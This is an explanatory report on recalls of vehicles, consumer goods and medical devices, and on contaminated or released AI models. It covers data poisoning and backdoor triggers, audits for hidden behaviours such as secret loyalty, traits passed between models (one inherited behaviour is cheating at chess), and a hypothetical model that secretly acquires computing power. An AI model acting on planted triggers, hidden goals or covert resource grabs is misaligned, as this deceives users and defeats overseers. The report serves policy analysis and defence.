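| US medicines | Within three working days of learning of certain quality problems | I (worst) to III | The FDA for a few kinds, such as vaccines; otherwise it can only ask |
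| EU consumer goods | Immediately | By level of risk, with extra duties if it is serious | National authorities |

The hazard class affects how much checking the company has to do. In the most serious medical recalls, the FDA may want the company to check with every business that received the product. In minor ones, it may accept checks with 2% of them, or none. NHTSA does not grade recalls by risk, so a recall for a misprinted tyre-pressure label has the same status as one for an exploding airbag, and owners have to judge the danger from the letter they receive.

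The company must send the recall letter by first-class mail within 60 days of its report to the regulator, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). If the repair is not ready by then, the company sends another letter when it is. It then reports its progress every quarter for two years and annually for another three.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers most consumer goods that have no safety law of their own. It lists a product's learning and predictive functions among the things that can affect its safety. In a recall, a company must contact every affected customer it can identify, and usually has to offer a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice must carry the heading "Product safety recall" and avoid terms that could make the danger seem smaller, including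 "voluntary".

### Why most recalls are voluntary

Most recalls are legally voluntary because the company agrees to act before anyone orders it to. Regulators like this because it is quick. If the CPSC had to prove its case at a hearing every time, dangerous products could stay in people's homes for years. The company gets a say in the remedy and the wording of the recall notice, and avoids an official finding that injured customers could use in court.

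A company that refuses to recall a product can face an order, a fine, lawsuits or a public warning from the regulator. A regulator may not need the power to order a recall to put pressure on a company. The FDA cannot order recalls of most medicines, but it can ask a court to seize the stock, and few pharmacies would keep selling a drug that the FDA had publicly called dangerous.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced a voluntary recall in December 2025 because its robotaxis had been driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would stop driving in Austin while children were travelling to and from school, as the school district had requested (Tanya Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's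 safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and NHTSA's formal demand for information is dated the next day (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo had already repaired the software by then, so the investigation may have had more influence on the decision to call the repair a recall than on the repair itself.

### How many products companies recover or repair

NHTSA calculates a recall's completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired, or inspected and found not to need repair, by the number recalled. It first subtracts from the recalled total any vehicles the company reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. If a company recalled 100,000 cars, owners had scrapped 5,000 and dealers repaired 57,950, the rate would be 57,950 ÷ 95,000, or 61%.

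By the fifth quarter of each recall, major carmakers had repaired an average of 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022. The annual figure ranged from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls. The companies reported these figures themselves, and NHTSA says it cannot verify them.

The completion rate varies widely with vehicle age. Among 2022 recalls, it was 82.9% if the oldest vehicle involved was from model year 2022, but 42.1% if it was from 2015. New cars go back to dealers for warranty work, and the dealers know who bought them, while older cars change hands and end up with independent mechanics. Delay also seems to matter, since the rate is roughly 80% when a repair is available within 60 days and roughly 50% when owners wait a year.

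The recalls of Takata airbags, which could explode, faced two problems: some of the cars were 20 years old, and replacement parts ran short. Mercedes-Benz repaired 12.2% of its vehicles in these recalls by the fifth quarter, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. NHTSA eventually had to prioritize the scarce parts, based partly on the cars' age and exposure to heat and humidity. Completion rates improved significantly from 2018, when carmakers were also contacting owners more and offering incentives.

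The correction rate for household goods appears similar to that for cars, but it includes units that never reached consumers. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed cases from 2014 to 2016, counting units still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are much easier to recover. Suppose a company has made 100,000 heaters, of which 60,000 are still in warehouses and 40,000 are in people's homes. If it retrieves all of the heaters in warehouses but only 2,400 of those in homes, it will report a correction rate of 62.4%, even though 94% of the heaters in homes have not been recovered. The EU would call the retrieval from warehouses a withdrawal, and only the retrieval from homes a recall.

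Figures for products already in people's homes are much lower. For children's products the average share was 22%, according to Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024). The American safety group made 96 requests for official records on products recalled in 2022, but only 34 of the reports it received had enough data to use, according to its *Recall Reality* (2024). The recall of one baby bottle reached 100%. Companies that keep good records may also run better recalls, so the true average could be lower than 22%.

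Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate that owners return or discard only 6 to 10% of recalled products in general. Some owners never hear about the recall, some don't care, and others expect getting a refund to be too much trouble, which the campaign group says it often is.

These figures probably make recalls look somewhat worse than they are, because many people throw a cheap product away without telling anyone. For this reason, the GAO, the US congressional auditor, criticised the CPSC for relying on the correction rate alone. The CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* defines success more broadly, to include reducing the hazard and informing consumers. In a report to Congress on 32 recalls, the CPSC found that about 25% of the people believed to be using the products contacted the company, which is easier than returning a product.

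The records are also incomplete. For recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, the GAO found that only 61% of companies had submitted more than three-quarters of their required monthly reports.

| Recalled products | Share corrected | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US cars and light trucks, 2010–2022 | 61% | Companies' own unverified counts |
| US consumer goods, 2014–2016 | 65% | Includes unsold stock |
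| US children's products in consumers' hands, 2022 | 22% | Nearly two-thirds of the records missing or too thin |
| Consumer goods in general | 6–10% | An estimate that a campaign group cites |

Vehicles have some advantages over cheap goods in a recall. Governments register cars, so a carmaker can find the current owner, while the maker of a $15 heater often doesn't know who bought it. The car's owner can take it to a dealer, where trained staff repair it for free, and the repair protects something worth thousands of dollars. The heater's owner may have to print a label and find a box to get a $15 refund.

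### Recalls by software update

Software recalls can avoid most of these difficulties because the company sends the repair to the product. Waymo has an easier job than most companies because it owns its robotaxis and knows which software each one runs.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the school-bus defect. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while children were getting off.

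The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall came weeks later, and Waymo did not have to send letters to owners. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The completion rate was therefore 100%, which almost no recall of physical goods achieves. But the repair may not have worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

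In June 2026 Waymo also recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It began the update on 16 June and had installed it on every driverless vehicle by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, after the update, three of its robotaxis entered a closed freeway section near San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

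A completion rate counts the repairs a company has installed, whether or not they work. For a cracked brake hose, the gap between installed and working repairs is small, because a new hose either holds or leaks. Driving software has to handle widely varying road layouts and human behaviour, so an update that passes tests based on last month's incidents can still fail in a slightly different situation. An update can also add a defect to the whole fleet about as easily as it can remove one. The August release introduced the school-bus fault, which the November release was supposed to fix.

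A recall is useful even when a company has already sent out the repair, because the company has to describe the defect and the remedy in public, and the regulator can later check one against the other. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might drive onto flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described only an interim remedy, and the regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report. NHTSA also counts remote updates among the features that mark a recall as high-risk and worth closer monitoring.

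When no repair is ready, a company can restrict what the product does. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had already completed the update to fix this. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo had stopped driving on US freeways while it worked on a remedy (The Straits Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

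California's order is arguably stronger than either recall, because the state will lift it only when Waymo shows that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. One advantage of a permit system over a recall alone is that the regulator can make the company prove that its repair works.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide the best statistics on recalls of AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. Nearly all had reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not have to test it prospectively on people.

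Companies had recalled 60 of the devices in the study, or 6.3%. The study counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event, for a total of 182. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to errors in diagnosis or measurement. Another 44 involved delays or loss of function.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same process. When the study ended, 108 (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An unresolved recall may only be waiting for the FDA to close the file, so the faulty product may no longer be in use.

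Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. It is also possible that large companies sell more units and are better at finding and reporting faults, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

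A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar but slightly lower recall rate. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After the study adjusted for other features, missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39% higher risk of recall, but the range of plausible values included no increase.

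Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were purely software. Software alone may be safer, since it has no parts that can overheat or break. But Lee and colleagues had to exclude updates not labelled as recalls, and a company that can repair its product overnight has less reason to use the label. Official statistics may therefore miss many of the faults in software-only products, the ones that most resemble a hosted AI model.

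Ren and colleagues also found that the problems reported most often among recalled devices involved people using them in ways the manufacturer had not expected. New instructions or training might address these problems better than new code.

### Alerts that cross borders

A recall order applies only in the country that issued it, but countries can share information about it. The EU's main system for doing this is Safety Gate. If Polish inspectors order a toy off the market because children could choke on it, Poland enters the brand, batch number, photographs and hazard in the system. Authorities in the rest of the EU, and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, then look for the toy in their own markets and report what they did. The system carried 4,137 alerts in 2024. The European Commission can also impose EU-wide measures in serious cases, though national authorities have to enforce them.

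Worldwide cooperation is looser. The OECD runs GlobalRecalls, a portal where anyone can search recall notices from many countries. It also runs a separate monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's entry on the June recall, OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), summarises the defect and the company's response. Regulators elsewhere can learn which behaviour to test for from this entry, but neither service can order anyone to act.

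Matching notices from different countries also takes a lot of work. Ren and colleagues used a purpose-built tool to collect safety notices about medical devices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries. They found 909 that matched the AI devices in their study, but only 179 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant notices, such as those about accessories. A shared identifier for each product would have avoided much of this work.

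### What a recall relies on

All these systems depend on someone describing the defect precisely. Engineers can reproduce, repair and retest a defect such as "the car may enter a closed construction zone at speed." If a regulator said only that the car was unsafe, nobody could tell when the recall was finished.

The company also has to know which units are affected and where they are. Cars have identification numbers, medicines have batch numbers, and Waymo had a record of the software on every vehicle. There is no equivalent register of who has copies of a published AI model.

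A recall needs somebody who is responsible for the work and able to pay for it. Takata went bankrupt in 2017 with millions of its airbags still on the road. The recalls continued because the law also held the carmakers responsible, and they had the dealers, customer records and money to carry them out. If a small manufacturer that sells directly to the public fails, there is no other company to take over its recalls.

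Finally, a recall needs a remedy that people will accept. A refund works for a heater because its owner can buy another one. But someone who needs their recalled car to get to work will often keep driving it if the replacement part won't arrive until next year.

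## When is a model contaminated, and can it be repaired instead of recalled?

A mechanic can repair a car recalled for a faulty airbag by replacing the airbag. But a defect that an AI model acquired in training may be spread across billions of weights, mixed with everything useful the model learned. Developers can sometimes remove such a defect, but often they only hide it, and it can be hard to tell which they have done.

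"Contaminated" has no settled legal meaning. It can describe at least four problems:

- The developer trained the model on data that it had no right to use.
- Somebody planted a behaviour by slipping harmful material into the training data, which is known as poisoning.
- The model inherited a trait from another model whose outputs it trained on.
- The model learned something dangerous, such as how to work with deadly viruses, from ordinary and lawful text.

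Contamination alone is a poor reason to put a company on a denylist. A developer that uses unlawful data is usually at fault, but one whose model somebody poisoned may be the victim of a crime, and one whose model contains too much virology knowledge may have broken no rule.

### Unlawful data and unlearning

Investigators usually use a company's records to find unlawful training data, because a model trained on such data can still work well. Suppose Larkfield trained its referral-letter model on 100,000 letters, and its files show that it took 2,000 of them from a hospital without permission. That is about as certain as a finding of contamination can be. Without the files, investigators would have to infer the training data from the model's answers, which is much less reliable.

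Larkfield could train the model again on the other 98,000 letters. Retraining the largest models is very expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove the influence of particular data, known as machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define success strictly. If D is all the training data and F is the part to forget, the model after unlearning should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. Chance plays a part in training, so they compare the whole range of models that each procedure could produce:

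difference (unlearned models, models retrained without F) ≤ τ

Here τ is a small tolerance.

By this standard, a model that fails on all 2,000 letters has not necessarily unlearned them. A model never trained on the letters would still sort most of them correctly, so failing on all of them would suggest that Larkfield had only trained its model to avoid them.

Yoon and colleagues argue that many techniques researchers call unlearning work this way. They make certain answers less likely, overwrite facts or train the model to refuse. Rewording the question or training the model a little further can be enough to bring the "forgotten" material back. A model may also keep a skill it learned from the data. If a developer trained it on somebody else's worked solutions to mathematics problems, for instance, the model might stop reproducing the solutions but remain better at mathematics because of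 them.

Fully checking whether unlearning worked requires comparing the model with a retrained one, and a developer that has the retrained model doesn't need the unlearned one. Researchers can instead test a method on small models, which take less compute to retrain, and hope that it works similarly on large ones. A regulator should probably treat a developer's claim of unlearning in a very large model as a claim of suppression only, unless the developer has better evidence.

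### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has often avoided the problem of unlearning by ordering companies to delete the whole model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement because the company must give up the model, much as a fraudster must give up the profits.

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of deceptively collecting Facebook users' data. The order, quoted in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, required the company to delete the data and anything derived from it, including "any algorithms or equations". In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the company was accused of misleading users about when it applied facial recognition and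 of keeping their photos after promising to delete them. Mintz, a law firm, notes that the settlement covered models developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected data, so even a small share of such data was enough.

Deleting only the data would have left Everalbum with most of the benefit. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its data and keeps working after the data is deleted.

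More orders followed in 2023. CyberScoop reported that an education technology company had to delete models built with schoolchildren's data. Amazon's home security camera company, Ring, had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*. Mintz (2024) reports that the order against a pharmacy chain described earlier came from a settlement with Rite Aid.

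On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss the legal scholar Christina Lee's article about this remedy. Lee counts at least nine FTC settlements of this kind after the first, and thinks they combine two different ideas. Deleting a model because of how the company built it takes away a wrongful gain, while deleting one because of the harm it does is closer to a product recall. The Rite Aid order shows that a remedy can do one without the other. The FTC objected to how the company used a facial recognition system it had bought from someone else, but the order covered models derived from the photos Rite Aid had collected, so it may not have reached the model that caused the harm.

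The FTC has since become less keen on ordering deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion orders "the more extreme measures", though still available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match that required no deletion. Its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

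The limits of the remedy remain uncertain because the FTC obtained it through settlements. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the agency can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not order.

### Is deletion out of proportion?

*Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that deleting a model will often be a disproportionate remedy, and gives the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. Suppose a developer spent $300 million on a model and 0.1% of its training text was unlawful. On the crude assumption that all text contributed equally, the unlawful part would account for $300,000 of that. Deletion would destroy a thousand times as much, and customers who had done nothing wrong would lose the model too.

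The usual reply is that deletion should be a severe penalty. Gesser and colleagues describe it as a strong punishment and deterrent, because complex models can take years and millions of dollars to develop and are hard to replace. A developer that could settle the matter for $300,000 might treat the payment as the price of the data.

This is a good argument for a large penalty, but a fine can also be large, and it leaves the hospitals with a working model. Deletion makes most sense when the company could not have built anything similar lawfully. If nearly all of a company's face photos were unlawful, deleting its model puts the company roughly where it would have been without the offence. If 99.9% of the training text was lawful and would have produced almost the same model by itself, it seems better to fine the developer heavily, make it delete the unlawful data and bar that data from its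 next training run. A court that still wants the model deleted could set a deadline that lets customers keep the old version until a clean one is ready.

### Planted behaviour

A small share of unlawful data may have little influence on a model, but a small share of poisoned data can change how it behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

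The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. In the standard training set for the largest of these models, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. A legal rule that ignored contamination below 0.01% of the training data would have missed every model that those 250 documents compromised.

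However, the planted behaviour was crude, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a habit of switching languages, which slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

Finding a planted behaviour is difficult because the model acts normally until something triggers it. A scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for phrases that change its internal processing in characteristic ways. People can use it without knowing the behaviour in advance. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion weights, but the scanner needs access to the weights and works best if the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner does not repair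 the models it flags, and AI News notes that the main option is to discard them.

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging:

- Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 poisoned models and tested whether someone who knew what behaviour to fear could find the trigger. Their best method ranked the right phrase first in 14 of 28 configurations, but they had included that phrase among the roughly 24,000 candidates. No method found every planted behaviour.
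- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs had anything to do with it. This tested the idea of waiting for the behaviour to surface by itself, so Microsoft's full scanner might do better.
- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, even though it could make ten guesses each time.

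Investigators can also report hidden behaviour in a model that has none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor that did not know what to look for examined answers from an unmodified model. It correctly concluded that the model had no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time in one setting and about half the time in two others. When it was wrong, it usually invented a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged.

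False alarms matter more when contamination is rare. Suppose a regulator scans 1,000 models, ten of which are poisoned, with a much better tool that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It would flag about 28 models, and 20 of them would be clean. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but ordering a recall on that basis alone would be unfair. Once investigators have the trigger, they can show anyone the behaviour on demand and be nearly certain that the model is contaminated, though they can never be that certain that a model is clean.

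Repairs have had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove planted behaviour by pruning, which means deleting parts of a model. Removing half of certain parts cut the success rate of triggers that stop a model refusing harmful requests from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For triggers that made a model's tone hostile, heavier pruning made the hostility more common. A more reliable repair is to retrain from a copy saved before the poisoned data entered, provided the developer kept one and knows when the contamination began.

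### Traits inherited from another model

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on traits that the teacher's outputs do not visibly contain, which they called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises their main experiment:

1. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl.
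2. The teacher produced sequences of numbers that did not mention it.
3. They trained a student model on those numbers.
4. They asked the student about its preferences. It named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that gave malicious answers also began to give harmful ones, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful clues had remained in the data. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

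The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that it can also occur between different models if the training questions are broad enough.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they adjusted all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on context. One student model named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% without that instruction, close to an untrained model's 9%.

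Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more worrying traits can pass through too. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. Another student cheated at computer chess in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, all the students were trained with LoRA, so these results do not answer Nief and colleagues. Since LoRA is very common, a defect that spreads only through LoRA training could still spread widely.

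Filtering the training data is little help when there is nothing visible to remove. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the weights instead. They train the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how each changes the weights. Skills vary between datasets, while an inherited trait should change the weights in nearly the same way each time. Their estimate of the trait is proportional to

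S⁻¹ × Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes differ between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of S plays down whatever varies and leaves what is consistent. The researchers can then exaggerate that change to see what the trait is, or subtract it.

This worked for animal preferences with almost no loss of ability. But the calculation always produces an answer, even if the model has no trait, so Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure. Behaviours may also be harder to find than favourite words. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), an auditor that saw only the finished student detected inherited word preferences almost perfectly, but could neither detect nor block an inherited behaviour. If the trait is serious, the safest remedy is to go back to a copy that never trained on the teacher's outputs. Other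 models may have trained on the student, and they would have to be found separately.

### Dangerous knowledge

Testers can find dangerous knowledge in a model by questioning it. A correct answer proves that the model has the knowledge, but a refusal or a wrong answer may only mean that the developer has suppressed it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared suppressing dangerous knowledge in a model with never teaching it. The researchers removed documents that seemed to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, then trained models of 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much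 as models with safeguards added after training. According to earlier research cited in the paper, people can undo such added safeguards within several hundred steps.

Filtering training data has two drawbacks as a repair. It has to happen before training, so fixing an existing model means training it again from scratch. A filtered model can also still use dangerous facts that somebody puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool.

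Suppression is much more useful for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, because users cannot retrain a hosted model and the provider can check requests and answers. Someone who holds an open-weight model can remove the same safeguards within hours.

### Choosing between a patch, retraining and a recall

A patch changes an existing model or the software around it, for example with a filter or some extra training. Retraining produces a new model without the cause of the defect. A recall may be necessary while either repair is under way. A regulator could choose between them by asking these questions in order:

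1. Could the model cause serious harm before a repair is ready? If so, its use should stop now, and the choice of repair can wait.
2. Is the problem how the developer made the model, or what it does? A patch can improve behaviour, but it cannot make unlawful data lawful.
3. Can independent testers reproduce the defect, and does it stay away when they vary the tests? If not, nobody can show that a patch worked, and the developer should retrain from a clean copy.
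4. Can the people who hold the model undo the patch? If so, it protects only against accidents, and a serious danger calls for a recall, however incomplete.

The answers will usually lead to something like this:

| Contamination | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful data | Fine and delete the data; retrain if the model depended on it | The same, plus withdrawal of the files if the developer must delete the model |
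| Planted behaviour | Suspend if dangerous, then retrain from a clean copy | Recall if dangerous, with a clean replacement |
| Inherited trait | Patch if mild and measurable; otherwise retrain | Offer a retrained version; recall if the trait is dangerous |
| Dangerous knowledge | Patch, and keep testing | Filter the data before release; recall if the model is already out and the danger is serious |

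## Can a released model be called back?

Replacing a contaminated model with a clean one works only if somebody can shut down the old copies. A developer can usually do this for a model on its own servers but not for downloaded weights, and much commercial AI falls between these two cases.

### Five forms of release

| Where the model runs | Who can disable it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
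| The developer's servers | The developer | Hours | Nothing in use, unless somebody has stolen the weights |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud provider, on the developer's or a regulator's instructions | Hours to days | Any copies the provider keeps |
| A customer's own site | The customer | Days to months | Backups, and copies at sites that ignore the notice |
| A device | The maker, through an update | Perhaps two weeks if the device is online | Devices that are offline or no longer get updates |
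| Downloaded weights | Each person who holds a copy | No limit | Probably most copies |

The times are rough estimates because few companies have had to take a model offline. The best-documented case is the US order of June 2026 that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *Grounded* (aicentral) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that requests to either model returned an error by 9:59 p.m. A developer can also restore an earlier version of a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

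If other clouds also host the model, more companies have to act. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on its own services, while access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still to come, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). A partner that holds the weights could also refuse to switch the model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore recommends that developers require such partners to comply with the developers' shutdown decisions.

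A developer may have no control over a copy at a customer's site. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down the version of Claude it delivers to the Pentagon, and when the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, it gave its own staff 180 days to do so. A developer could design the software to stop working unless it renews its permission every month. But then a hospital could lose the model just because its internet connection broke, and the Pentagon might well call such a switch a supply chain risk.

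Devices are easier to recall if they are online and the maker knows where they are. Waymo needed 12 days to update its robotaxis in November 2025, but it owned every car. The maker of a household device has to wait until the owner connects it. Casper and colleagues discuss "hardware locking", which ties a model to particular secure chips and might give a developer some control after the sale. They expect it to be useful in niche applications at best, because it needs specialised hardware.

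OpenAI could not have done what it did with GPT-4o if that model's weights had been open. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and nobody can reverse that release. Hosting sites can still take the files down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Cloud providers could do more if they recognised the model, because most large-scale use of AI, including open-weight models, runs on their machines.

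### What share would a recall reach?

Suppose Larkfield releases its next referral-letter model in all five forms, and 10,000 copies are in use when doctors find a serious fault. A month after the recall, the results might look like this.

| Form | Copies | Letters per week | Share reached | Copies stopped | Letters per week stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's servers | 50 | 400,000 | 100% | 50 | 400,000 |
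| Other clouds | 150 | 300,000 | 100% | 150 | 300,000 |
| Hospitals' own sites | 400 | 200,000 | 90% | 360 | 180,000 |
| Handheld devices | 4,000 | 40,000 | 70% | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| Downloaded weights | 5,400 | 60,000 | 10% | 540 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | | 3,900 | 914,000 |

The recall has reached 3,900 ÷ 10,000 = 39% of the copies but 914,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 91% of the letters, because a few hosted copies handle most of them. The second figure assumes that, within each form, the copies that stopped were as busy as those that did not.

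Which figure matters depends on the danger. If the model marks urgent letters as routine, the recall has protected about nine patients in ten. The 6,100 remaining copies matter much more if the model can help someone make a weapon, and the people who ignored the recall are then likely to include those a regulator most wants to reach.

Both percentages are also less certain than they look. Larkfield knows how many copies run on its servers, but it can only guess how many downloads are still in use, since one person may download a model ten times and another may copy it to ten machines. It may also have missed altered versions. If it missed 2,000 altered copies that are in use, and the recall reaches none of them, the share of copies recalled falls to 3,900 ÷ 12,000, or about 33%. A regulator should publish the estimated total along with the percentage.

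### Corrections short of a shutdown

A provider that still controls a model rarely has to choose between leaving it alone and switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe five groups of measures:

- Restrict users, by blocking particular people or by keeping only approved customers.
- Restrict frequency, for example by capping the number of requests per hour.
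- Restrict features. A provider might filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can consider at once, or stop customers from fine-tuning it.
- Restrict uses, such as high-stakes decisions or letting the model operate other software.
- Shut the model down. This ranges from taking it off the market to destroying it, and may include a ban on its return until an independent review.

A provider can combine these measures, and some can start automatically. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, access closes for everyone except essential customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The essential customers still get strange answers about biology. Restricting users does not solve the problem because the model is secretly using other people's requests to obtain more computing power. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan lets the head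 of the security team order a full shutdown.

Developers need to make that plan before the emergency. O'Brien and colleagues want them to decide in advance which events trigger which measures, who may order them, and which measures should happen automatically. Staff need to practise the plan. Developers should also know where every copy is running, and should agree a fallback with each customer whose work affects safety, such as an older model, ordinary software or trained people.

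A developer that has promised customers its service will run 99.9% of the time has a financial reason to restore a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such contracts include an exception for emergencies. Even with that exception, a developer that shuts down its model may lose customers to a less careful rival, which is one argument for having a regulator order all affected companies to act together.

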